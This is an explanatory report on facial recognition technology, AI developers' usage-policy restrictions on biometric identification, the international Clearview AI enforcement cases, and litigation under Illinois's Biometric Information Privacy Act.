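# Facial recognition and biometric identification clauses in AI developers' usage policies

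## What biometric identification is and what a usage policy does

Biometric identification means identifying someone from their body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints, voice or way of walking. Software does this by comparing one sample with many stored ones. Faces attract the most attention because a camera can capture them from a distance and the internet holds billions of photographs, many of them labelled with names. Clearview AI, an American company, built a search engine from such photographs. Illinois has regulated how private companies collect biometric data since 2008, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some biometric practices.

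Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish their own rules, called usage policies, on what customers and users may do with their models. Many of these policies restrict facial recognition databases, tracking people by their bodies, sorting people by biometric data and inferring emotions. These restrictions only partly overlap with the law.

### From a photograph to a match

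Face recognition begins with detection. A program scans the image, marks the area containing a face and locates a few landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, so that it can rotate and scale the face to a standard position. Detection shows only that a face is present, which is enough for a camera to focus.

A neural network then converts the cropped face into a face template, which is a list of numbers, usually 128 or 512. No single number represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour. Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A well-trained network can also do this for faces that were not in its training data, so an operator can add new people to a system without retraining it.

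The operator stores each template with a label, which may be a name, an account number or the address of the web page where the photograph appeared. When a new photograph arrives, the software computes its template and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two templates *a* and *b*:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value *s* approaches 1 as the two lists get closer to pointing in the same direction. The operator chooses a threshold *t*, and the software reports a match whenever *s* is at least *t*.

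No threshold sorts every pair correctly, because two photographs of one man taken twenty years apart may score lower than photographs of two sisters. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a low false match rate means little without the false non-match rate at the same threshold.

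### Why the size of the database matters

Take a false match rate of one in a million per comparison. On a telephone that unlocks for its owner's face, a stranger who picks it up triggers a single comparison and has one chance in a million of getting in. A search of a database with 10 million templates triggers 10 million comparisons. The expected number of wrong matches is the number of comparisons times the rate:

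10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the person in the photograph is in the database and the software finds them, the list of results includes the right name and about ten wrong ones. If the person is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong, and the operator may be unable to tell from the list which case applies.

The same software produces more wrong matches as the database grows. At a false match rate of one in a million, an office with 1,000 employees on file would see a wrong match about once in 1,000 searches for outsiders. The chance of at least one wrong match in a single search is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where *p* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of templates belonging to other people. That chance is roughly 63 per cent for a million templates and more than 99.99 per cent for 10 million. With a billion templates, the expected number of wrong matches per search is 1,000.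 A thousand searches a day against 10 million templates would produce about 10,000 wrong matches.

An operator can set a stricter threshold, but the system will then miss more of the people it should find. Reducing the 10-million search to one wrong match in every ten searches would require a false match rate of one in 100 million. Showing only the highest-scoring candidates shortens the list, but the top candidate may still be the wrong person. The arithmetic is also optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that all pairs of strangers are equally easy to confuse. Relatives look alike, and people of the same age, sex and ancestry do too, to a lesser degree.

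Untargeted scraping is the automated collection of whatever face images can be found, without looking for any particular person. It makes a face database larger, which increases both the number of people a search can find and the number it can wrongly name.

### Verification, identification, categorisation and emotion recognition

Unlocking a phone with a face is a form of verification, in which the software compares one face with one stored template to check a claimed identity. An airport gate does the same when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip. In biometric identification, nobody has claimed an identity, and the software compares one face with many templates to find a match. A police officer does this when running a still from a shop's camera through a database of arrest photographs.

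Biometric categorisation uses people's biometric data to assign them to groups. For example, a camera system might label pedestrians by presumed ethnicity without learning their names. Emotion recognition infers a person's emotions or intentions, as when call-centre software rates a caller's voice for anger. Both usually rely on a classifier, a program trained to label inputs, and neither needs a database of known people. Their errors are harder to catch than a misidentification, which a person can disprove with a passport, because no document shows what someone was feeling.

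The activities are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A company that stores a template for each employee to verify them at the door could also search those templates for a face on its security cameras, which would be identification, without collecting new data. Each law also defines biometric data in its own way. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inference from biometric data, so it excludes software that detects anger in the wording of a typed complaint. Among the developers, Microsoft restricts all four activities in its code of conduct for enterprise AI services.

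### What a general-purpose model can contribute

The models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT can be used in face recognition, although they are not face search engines. They do not come with a database of templates to search, and they do not return a similarity score with a tested threshold.

One way a model can help with biometric identification is by writing the software. A user can ask for one program that downloads profile photographs from a website, runs each through a freely available face recognition library and saves the resulting templates, and another that searches them. The model produces text and never processes a face. The programs run on the user's own computer and keep working even if the AI developer later closes the user's account.

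Many models also accept images. If a user submits a photograph of a stranger and asks for a description, a school crest, a name badge or a street sign in the background may identify the person without a face template. A user can also submit two photographs and ask whether they show the same person, which is an informal verification. Without a known false match rate, nobody can work out how often such answers will be wrong.

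A model can also work as an agent, operating other software on the user's behalf. An agent with a web browser could upload a photograph to a face search website, read the results, open the linked pages and report the person's name, employer and home town. The website does the matching, while the agent does the tedious work that used to limit how many strangers one person could look up in an evening.

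Developers have begun to assign responsibility for such work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for the actions their agents take through tools, browsers and connected systems. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, now contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) make them responsible for what Grok does for them when it browses, runs code or interacts with other services. Microsoft requires customers to ensure that any autonomous system they build complies with its code of conduct.

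### A usage policy is a term in a contract

A usage policy usually sits on its own web page, and the terms of service make it binding. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between the user and the company that includes its usage policy. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a person agrees to the terms just by using the services. Business customers accept separate documents. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the usage policies by reference, which means that naming them in the contract makes them part of it. The enterprise edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* does the same with the company's acceptable use policy "as it may be updated from time to time", so customers who sign also accept future changes to the policy.

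The published policy is a default that the developer and a customer can agree to change. OpenAI noted in *We’re updating our Usage Policies*, which announced its latest revision, that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. Someone who reads only the public page may therefore not know which rule applies to a particular large customer.

A usage policy applies most simply to people who use a developer's chatbot directly. Much of the traffic, however, comes through the application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build a model into their own products. Anthropic addresses its policy to everyone who submits inputs, including the end users of those products. But a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it, and somebody who types a question into a bank's chatbot may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, so in practice the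 developer has to enforce its policy through the bank.

The law firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a company with a customer-facing chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to the behaviour of its own users, and should consider whether its terms of use cover this. GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, has terms of this kind. A change recorded in Van Hoogenstyn's *Update AUP's restricted fields of use for AI features* added biometric restrictions to GitLab's policy that closely resemble those of the model developers. GitLab may have been passing its suppliers' terms on to its users, though the resemblance alone does not establish this.

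Resale through cloud companies adds another party. Anthropic's policy explicitly covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. Google (2026), in a version of its cloud policy dated 9 February and since replaced, barred customers and resellers from engaging in the listed conduct or allowing third parties to do so. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and applies its own code of conduct there. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for an application that only uses a model to run its features. The same chatbot can also come under different contracts. SpaceXSI's consumer terms exclude Grok on the social network X, where X's own terms apply.

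Some developers also let people download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the model on their own machines. In that case, the licence contains the condition. xAI permits commercial use of its downloadable Grok 2 only if users follow its acceptable use policy. Meta similarly attaches a policy to its Llama models. The developer of a downloaded model has no account to monitor and does not see any of the prompts.

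### How the policy differs from a statute and from training

A statute applies to anyone within its jurisdiction, including a company that trains its own face recognition network and buys nothing from an AI developer. A usage policy does not apply to that company, but it can apply to a customer in a country with no biometric privacy law. The developer can also change the policy quickly. OpenAI, for example, lists 14 revisions between February 2021 and October 2026. The person in the photograph, whom European data protection law calls the data subject, is usually not a party to the contract between the developer and the customer.

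Anthropic's usage policy forbids violations of applicable law, so a customer who uses Claude to break a biometric privacy statute also breaches the policy. A customer can also breach a policy without breaking the law, because a developer may forbid what the law permits. OpenAI says its rules are not a substitute for legal requirements. Marks & Clerk call contractual self-regulation a step in a positive direction but leave open whether it is enough without government regulation.

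A usage policy sets duties for people, and developers separately train their models to decline certain requests. A model may therefore refuse a request that the policy allows or comply with one that it forbids. Anthropic also runs real-time safeguards that can block an output, and it cautions that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

A model cannot fully enforce a usage policy's rules on face matching. The code for an office door that employees have agreed to use may be identical to the code for a secret database of strangers. The difference is whether the people concerned consented, which the model usually cannot check from the conversation. The contract therefore places the duty on the customer, who is in a position to know.

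### The policies and their dates

Anthropic's date in the table comes from its announcement of 8 October 2026, as Marks & Clerk report it. The date in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is when the policy was last modified. Microsoft may have revised its code since version 2.0. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in online terms, recorded the date printed in xAI's policy. Meta dates its licence by model version.

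| Developer | Document | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage Policy | 12 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Usage Policies | 20 November 2026 |
| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | 17 December 2024 |
| Microsoft | Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, version 2.0 | 1 April 2025 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Community License Agreement, with its Acceptable Use Policy | 5 April 2025 |
| Mistral | Usage Policy | Unconfirmed |
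| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | Acceptable Use Policy | 14 August 2026 |

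## The Clearview AI cases

Clearview AI copies photographs of faces from public websites and sells searches of them, mostly to police. It is the best-documented case of a face database built by untargeted scraping, and regulators and courts on three continents have examined it. Most of the regulators concluded that the database was unlawful, but enforcing those findings against a company in New York has been much harder. Two of the longest-running cases, one in London and one in Chicago, are unfinished.

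### How the system works

The most detailed public account of the system comes from Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, who gave evidence to a British tribunal in 2022. In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal reprinted the findings of fact that the lower tribunal drew from his evidence.

Clearview collects images using crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and copy the images on them. It runs one crawler across the open web and buys more images from contractors, whose crawlers each target a single site with many pictures likely to interest Clearview's clients. Websites can use a robots.txt file to request that crawlers stay out. Clearview's own crawler follows these requests, but the contractors' crawlers do not. None of the crawlers accesses password-protected pages. Clearview also blocks its crawlers from tens of thousands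 of adult websites, and at the time it took nothing from Snapchat or TikTok, for technical reasons.

The crawler saves each image with the address of the page, any caption and, for a social media picture, the profile's name, link and description. It also saves any metadata the camera stored in the file, which occasionally includes where the photo was taken. Since 2022 Clearview has discarded any image without a face. It computes a face template, which it calls a set of facial vectors, for each face in the remaining images. To make searches faster, the company stores similar templates near one another, a step it calls indexing.

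When a client uploads a photograph of someone, the system returns up to 120 images in order of similarity, each with a link to the page it came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. The client has to decide whether the faces match; the system gives no percentage and does not state that the person has been identified. The client can also attach an alert to the photograph, so the system reports any matching image the crawlers copy later.

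The tribunal recorded that Clearview scored above 99 per cent in accuracy tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That figure alone is weak evidence of accuracy in a search of 20 billion templates, where even a false match rate of one in a billion would produce about 20 wrong matches. However, Clearview uses a strict threshold and returns nothing when no candidate meets it.

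### The size of the database and its customers

Bilyk (2026) recounts in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* that the early lawsuits put the database at more than three billion photographs. By October 2022, the estimate before the British tribunal was over 20 billion, with 75 million more added each day. Clearview AI claimed more than 30 billion in a press release after its tribunal win in October 2023. The Upper Tribunal wrote of "tens of billions" in October 2025.

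These figures count images, and one person may appear in hundreds of them. They are also rough. At 75 million images a day, the database would have grown by about 27 billion in a year, so either the crawlers slowed down after 2022 or the company's later figure was a minimum well below the actual total.

Clearview's customers have changed more than its method. They originally included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage, according to Judge Hamilton's opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago in *In re Clearview AI* (2026). The plaintiffs in that case alleged that Clearview had also given access to political allies, including members of Congress. A small number of British clients made 721 searches during a trial between June 2019 and March 2020. Since 2022 at the latest, Clearview has sold only to government agencies and their contractors.

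### Canada and Australia: collection without consent

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec published a joint report on Clearview in February 2021. They found that it had collected Canadians' images and created biometric data from them without consent, for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. They recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting images of people there and delete those it had. Clearview had already left the Canadian market, but it rejected the findings. The three provincial regulators issued binding orders in December 2021, though neither the report nor the orders imposed a fine.

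Clearview challenged the British Columbia order and lost twice, most recently in the province's Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026. The law firm BLG, in *Beyond BC* (2026), draws two main points from the ruling. First, collecting British Columbians' personal information is likely to create a real and substantial connection with the province, so its privacy law can apply to a foreign company, even one that no longer does business there. Second, the privacy commissioner could reasonably read the exemption for "publicly available" information narrowly. Even when a company does not need consent, the province's law requires it to have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

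Australia's Information Commissioner reached a similar result in October 2021. She found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means, and ordered it to stop collecting images of people in Australia and to destroy those it already had within 90 days. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal upheld the central finding on consent in 2023. In August 2024, a new privacy commissioner announced that she would take no further action against the company. She had not confirmed that Clearview had destroyed the images, and Australia did not fine the company either.

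### The European Union: no lawful basis

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who processes personal data needs one of six lawful bases, only one of which is consent. Another is the company's legitimate interests, provided that the data subject's interests do not outweigh them. Biometric data used to identify someone are a "special category" and need a further justification under Article 9.

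Clearview did not have people's consent, and the authorities did not accept its commercial interest in selling searches as a substitute. Italy's authority, the Garante, also found that Clearview had not told people about the processing and was using their photographs for a purpose unrelated to the one they were posted for. The Greek and Dutch authorities also found breaches of the special-category rules. The French authority, the CNIL, ruled against Clearview because it had no lawful basis, did not respect people's rights to see and erase their data, and did not cooperate.

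| Country | Date | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply | Stop collecting without a lawful basis and delete within two months |
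| Netherlands | Announced 3 September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued | Stop the violations |

The fines total €95.7 million, excluding the conditional Dutch penalty. Clearview was not known to have paid any of them by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. According to noyb, European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. A further penalty can achieve little in these circumstances, as the French case shows. The CNIL imposed the extra €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed the first order.

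### The United Kingdom: whose monitoring counts

In the UK, Clearview challenged the regulator's jurisdiction in court. On 18 May 2022 the Information Commissioner, who heads the data protection regulator known as the ICO, fined the company £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice. He had found that Clearview had no lawful basis for processing people's data, had no justification for using special-category data, and had breached people's rights to be informed, to see their data and to have it erased. Clearview appealed that June, disputing both the breaches and the Commissioner's jurisdiction. The First-tier Tribunal considered jurisdiction first, so no British tribunal has yet ruled on whether the scraping was lawful.

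The dispute concerns two provisions of the GDPR, which also apply, in adapted form, under the UK's version. Article 3(2)(b) extends the regulation to an organisation based abroad if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. Article 2(2)(a) excludes processing done in the course of an activity that "falls outside the scope of Union law". Clearview had no British office, and its clients at the time were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico. The Commissioner therefore had to show that Article 3(2)(b) covered Clearview's processing and that Article 2(2)(a) did not exclude it.

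The First-tier Tribunal decided on 17 October 2023 that the Information Commissioner had proved only half of this. It held that identifying someone is not enough to count as monitoring behaviour, because a description of behaviour needs a verb, something that the person is doing. But Clearview's results showed a good deal of behaviour, including where people lived, whom they associated with, whether they smoked and whether the police had arrested them. A police force that used the results to predict where a suspect would be was monitoring behaviour, even with a single search. Clearview itself was not, because computing and indexing templates is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about anyone's conduct. But its processing was closely related to its clients' monitoring, which they could not have done without the database.

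Clearview nevertheless won on the second provision. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's clients all worked in law enforcement or national security outside the UK and the EU. It reasoned that one state does not try to regulate another's activities, so the clients' activities and Clearview's processing in support of them fell outside the scope of EU law. It therefore held that the Commissioner had no power to issue either notice.

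The Commissioner appealed, and on 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. It read the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a) as covering only activities over which EU member states have kept control. On that reading, a private company's processing is not excluded just because it intersects with its clients' processing. *London calling*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the judges treated Clearview's processing as separate from that of its clients. The judges also doubted the factual basis of the earlier ruling. Biometric Update reported in *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* that they called the finding that Clearview acted exclusively to further government functions "unexplained".

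The Upper Tribunal also interpreted monitoring more broadly. It found that the term can cover the passive, automated collection, sorting and storing of data for later profiling, even if no person watches anyone and someone else does the profiling. Other foreign companies that build searchable indexes of British faces could therefore fall under UK law before they make a sale. Clearview's narrower reading is closer to ordinary English, since monitoring usually implies that somebody is watching. But it would also let companies divide the work, with one assembling the profiles and another reading them, which the First-tier Tribunal itself had warned against.

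According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Commissioner won on three of his four grounds of appeal. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and should pay. In December they gave Clearview permission to appeal on jurisdiction.

The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reported Clearview's arguments that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview's three grounds are that it does not monitor behaviour itself, that its processing does not relate to its clients' monitoring, and that work for foreign states is exempt in any case. Rijo (2026) set out these grounds in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of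 7.5m pound UK fine*, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner.

These grounds are linked. If the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal fails, because, according to Privacy International, Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities. The exemption for foreign state clients matters only if the clients do the monitoring and Clearview's processing relates to it. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal still has to hear its case on the breaches and the fine.

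### The United States: the ACLU settlement

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, and the strongest claims against Clearview relied on the law of a single state, Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to obtain consent before they collect face geometry, and lets people sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in 2020 and settled in May 2022.

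The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties anywhere in the country access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. Clearview also agreed not to sell to Illinois state and local agencies, including police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents opt out of appearing in search results. The settlement did not stop Clearview from scraping or require it to delete the database, and the company could continue to sell to federal agencies and to police in other states.

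Clearview also blocked searches of photographs whose metadata placed them in Illinois, and stopped computing templates from images with Illinois metadata, from servers with Illinois addresses and from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their address. These measures probably miss most photographs of Illinois residents. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only about 2 per cent of its images carried location data, because social media sites usually remove it from uploaded pictures. The location filter would also miss Illinois residents photographed elsewhere, such as on holiday in Florida.

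### The United States: the class settlement

The ACLU settlement paid nothing to the people in the database. Some of them had filed their own lawsuits after The New York Times revealed the company's existence in January 2020, and a judicial panel combined eleven of these in Chicago. The plaintiffs proposed a class of everyone in the United States whose biometric data was or had been in the database, with subclasses for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, where state laws allowed additional claims.

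Clearview could not afford a large payment. The mediator, a retired federal judge, concluded that it could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". A victory at trial might therefore have bankrupted it and left the class with little or nothing. The two sides instead agreed that if Clearview listed its shares on a stock market, merged or was sold, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake. Using a valuation of $225 million from January 2024, the stake was worth $51.75 million:

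0.23 × $225,000,000 = $51,750,000

Class members might have waited indefinitely for such an event, so a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or demand cash equal to 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. He had to make any cash demand by 30 September 2027.

The agreement placed no new limits on Clearview's business. Two members of the nationwide class objected that this made their compensation depend on the growth of the practice they had sued to stop. Rights groups and 23 state attorneys general also opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman still approved the settlement in March 2025. According to the National Law Review's summary, she reasoned that only the Illinois subclass had a strong claim to an order restricting Clearview,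 and that the ACLU settlement already addressed that claim.

The Seventh Circuit vacated her approval on 13 July 2026 but largely agreed with her on these points. Hamilton wrote that a settlement could be fair without an order against Clearview and could pay the class in something like equity. He found that the nationwide claims were speculative and that the objectors could not identify a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated.

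The settlement failed because of how it divided the money. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If one person from Illinois and one from Ohio were the only claimants, the Illinois resident would receive about 91 per cent of the fund. The court could not tell whether one share was fair, because every representative who approved the settlement lived in one of the four favoured states and nobody had negotiated for people elsewhere. The ratio might still be reasonable, since the Illinois statute offers damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, while Ohio residents had only a general claim of unjust enrichment against Clearview.

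Hamilton also warned about how those representatives had been chosen. All eight original representatives refused to agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. He called the substitution a potential "red flag" and told the district court to examine it if the parties return with a new agreement, which they are free to negotiate on different terms. A separate California case, Renderos v. Clearview AI, is due to go before a jury on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. That trial could directly test whether the database is legal, which neither settlement did.

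### Clearview's defences

Clearview says it uses only what anyone can see. Its sources include news sites, police mugshot pages and public social media. The British tribunal accepted that its crawlers do not bypass privacy controls. Ordinary search engines also copy public pages without asking the people pictured on them. This argument has been somewhat persuasive in the United States, where Hamilton noted that nobody accused Clearview of obtaining the photographs by hacking or deception.

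Regulators elsewhere have answered that a photo being publicly visible does not mean Clearview has permission to use it. A woman may have separately accepted her picture appearing in a friend's wedding album, in a local newspaper and on a running club's website. Clearview's template connects all three to her face, so a stranger with a fourth picture can find her name, her friends and where she runs on Saturdays, which none of the original pages made possible on its own.

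Clearview has also relied on freedom of speech. In the ACLU's case, it argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the collection and analysis of public photographs. The Illinois judge agreed in 2021 that creating templates deserved some protection, but held that the state could still require consent. Clearview partly succeeded in Alberta, where a judge held in May 2025 that the province's narrow definition of publicly available information violated freedom of expression, partly because it would also restrict ordinary search engines. The judge still accepted that Alberta could regulate Clearview.

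The First-tier Tribunal accepted Clearview's jurisdiction defence in part, while the courts in British Columbia rejected it. In practice the defence has protected Clearview better than these rulings suggest, because a regulator that wins on jurisdiction still has to collect any fine from a company with no local assets.

Clearview's strongest moral argument is that its searches help to solve crimes. By its own count, the company has helped investigators in thousands of cases, including crimes against children, homicides and searches for missing people. Coleman, who raised concerns about excessive surveillance and racial inequity, also noted that the database had helped to solve crimes and exonerate people who had been wrongly accused. Hamilton left it to legislatures to weigh these benefits against the concerns. The benefit is real, but it does not always depend on untargeted scraping, since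 police can also search their own arrest photographs. Clearview's advantage is that it can find people who have never been arrested, but they also have the least reason to expect to be in a police search tool.

### The wrong behind the decisions

The Canadian, Australian and European regulators applied different laws but made largely the same objection, that Clearview took photographs people had made public for one purpose and turned them into templates for another without asking them. In their view, Clearview did wrong by building the database, even before any client searched it. A good use later, such as finding a kidnapped child, would not make up for the lack of consent or lawful basis for scanning the faces of millions of other people. The American settlements contain no such finding, and the British courts have so far ruled only on who may regulate the company.

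A usage policy that bans customers from building facial recognition databases from scraped photographs addresses this same early stage. It is unconfirmed whether any AI developer wrote its clause with Clearview in mind. A developer could equally have started from Illinois's statute or the EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of faces, and similar wording is not enough to identify the source.

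## Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act

The ACLU sued Clearview under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA. When the legislature passed it, large companies were testing finger-scan payments at Illinois grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. Legislators worried that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. They left the technology legal but set conditions for companies that collect biometric data.

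### Scans of faces and photographs of faces

BIPA defines a biometric identifier as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". This definition excludes photographs, physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour, and information captured from patients in a health care setting. BIPA also covers biometric information, which is any information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify an individual.

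A shop in Chicago can keep an album of its customers' photographs without asking for a release. Its legal position is much weaker if it runs those photographs through software that computes a face template for each customer. Google argued that the Act's exclusion for photographs also covers anything derived from them, but a federal judge in Chicago rejected that argument in Rivera v. Google in 2017. Similar suits continue. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app to go ahead (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans*).

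Courts have also had to decide whether the Act covers a scan that nobody could use to identify the person. The phrase "used to identify an individual" appears in the Act's definition of biometric information but not in its definition of a biometric identifier. The federal appeals court for the western states still held in Zellmer v. Meta in 2024 that a biometric identifier must at least be capable of identifying someone. It rejected the claim of a man who had no Facebook account but appeared in photographs his friends uploaded. This reading helps AI developers whose software analyses faces without linking them to names, but it does not bind judges in Illinois.

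The Act applies to "private entities", which include individual people as well as companies. It does not cover state and local government agencies, contractors while they are working for those agencies, or financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. If someone in Chicago used a chatbot to write a face-search program and ran it on photographs of strangers, that person would be collecting the data. The chatbot's developer would be hard to describe as a collector, because it would never have received the photographs.

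### What a company must do

Before a company collects someone's biometric data, the Act requires it to tell them in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose and for how long, and to receive a written release. Since 2024 an electronic signature has been enough, which makes compliance easier for websites and apps. Employers may make the release a condition of employment, so a warehouse worker may sign only to avoid losing the job.

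The company must also publish a retention policy with a schedule for destroying the data. It must destroy the data once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. For example, a gym that uses fingerprints to admit members could not keep a former member's print indefinitely in case they rejoin.

The Act allows a company to disclose biometric data if the person consents, if the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested, or if a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. It forbids companies to sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data, with no exception for consent. Companies must also protect biometric data with reasonable care, and at least as well as they protect other sensitive information such as account numbers.

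### The right to sue without further harm

The Act gives "any person aggrieved by a violation" a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for a public authority. Someone who wins may recover $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The court can also award legal fees and issue an injunction.

For the law's first decade, it was unclear whether plaintiffs had to show harm beyond a missing notice or release. The test case involved Alexander Rosenbach, who was 14 when he visited Six Flags Great America on a school trip in 2014 and had to scan his thumb to get a season pass. According to the complaint, the park gave neither him nor his mother written notice, did not ask for a release, and kept his data although he never returned. Six Flags argued that he could not sue because he had suffered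 no actual injury.

The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice Karmeier (2019), in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp*, relied on an old meaning of "aggrieved", under which a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal right. He also compared BIPA with other Illinois statutes. The state's consumer fraud law expressly requires actual damage, while its law on the confidentiality of AIDS tests uses "aggrieved", as BIPA does, and does not require actual damage.

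The ruling made large class actions practical, because lawyers no longer had to prove what had happened to each person's data. *From Timeclocks To AI Notetakers* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, dates the surge in BIPA litigation to this decision. Most of the suits concerned employees' fingerprints on time clocks, but the largest settlement was Facebook's $650 million settlement over face scans of its users. Google later agreed to pay $100 million over a tool that grouped photographs by face (Hickey, *'They have to tell you they're going to collect it'*, CBS Chicago, 2022).

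### From one claim per scan to one recovery per person

Damages apply to "each violation", and a time clock scans the same finger several times a day. In Cothron v. White Castle, an employee of the hamburger chain scanned her fingerprint whenever she used the company's computer system. White Castle argued that a claim arose only at the first scan, which would have meant she sued too late. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission, so her suit could proceed.

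That answer had alarming consequences for employers. Suppose a company negligently scans 100 workers twice a day for 250 working days without a release. The number of scans is:

100 × 2 × 250 = 50,000

At $1,000 per scan, damages would come to $50 million, or $500,000 for each worker. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court conceded that the legislature had probably not meant to destroy businesses and that damages appeared to be discretionary, which would let a trial judge award less. But it left the problem to the legislature, which amended the Act on 2 August 2024.

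Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method has committed a single violation, for which that person can recover at most once. The same rule applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The table applies both ways of counting violations to the example.

| How the court counts | Negligent, $1,000 | Intentional or reckless, $5,000 |
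|---|---|---|
| Every scan | $50 million | $250 million |
| One recovery per worker | $100,000 | $500,000 |

An employer could still owe more than the lower figures. One that switched from fingerprints to face scans would have used two methods, and one that also sent the fingerprints to a payroll company could owe a further recovery for the disclosure. The amendment covers only the rules on collection and disclosure, not the retention policy, the ban on sales or the duty of care.

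### Cases already under way in 2024

The amendment did not specify whether it applied to suits already filed, and billions of dollars depended on the answer. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the Union Pacific railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. If the violations were intentional, he could claim $7.5 million if every scan counted separately, or $5,000 if he could recover only once for the collection of his fingerprints.

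On 1 April 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the railroad in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Chief Judge Brennan (2026) explained that when an Illinois amendment does not specify timing, courts apply procedural changes to pending cases but not substantive ones. Illinois treats a change to an existing remedy as procedural. The legislature put the new language in the section on damages and did not change the section on companies' duties, so in his view the amendment changed only what a plaintiff could recover.

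The plaintiffs replied that the amendment made a substantive change by turning thousands of violations into one. Another federal judge had accepted this argument in 2024, and it has some merit, since the amendment uses the words "a single violation". Brennan answered that the section on duties never mentions a "violation". He wrote that Cothron had decided when a claim arises for the purpose of time limits, not how many awards a person could collect. He acknowledged that the Cothron judges had sometimes used "violation" and "claim" interchangeably.

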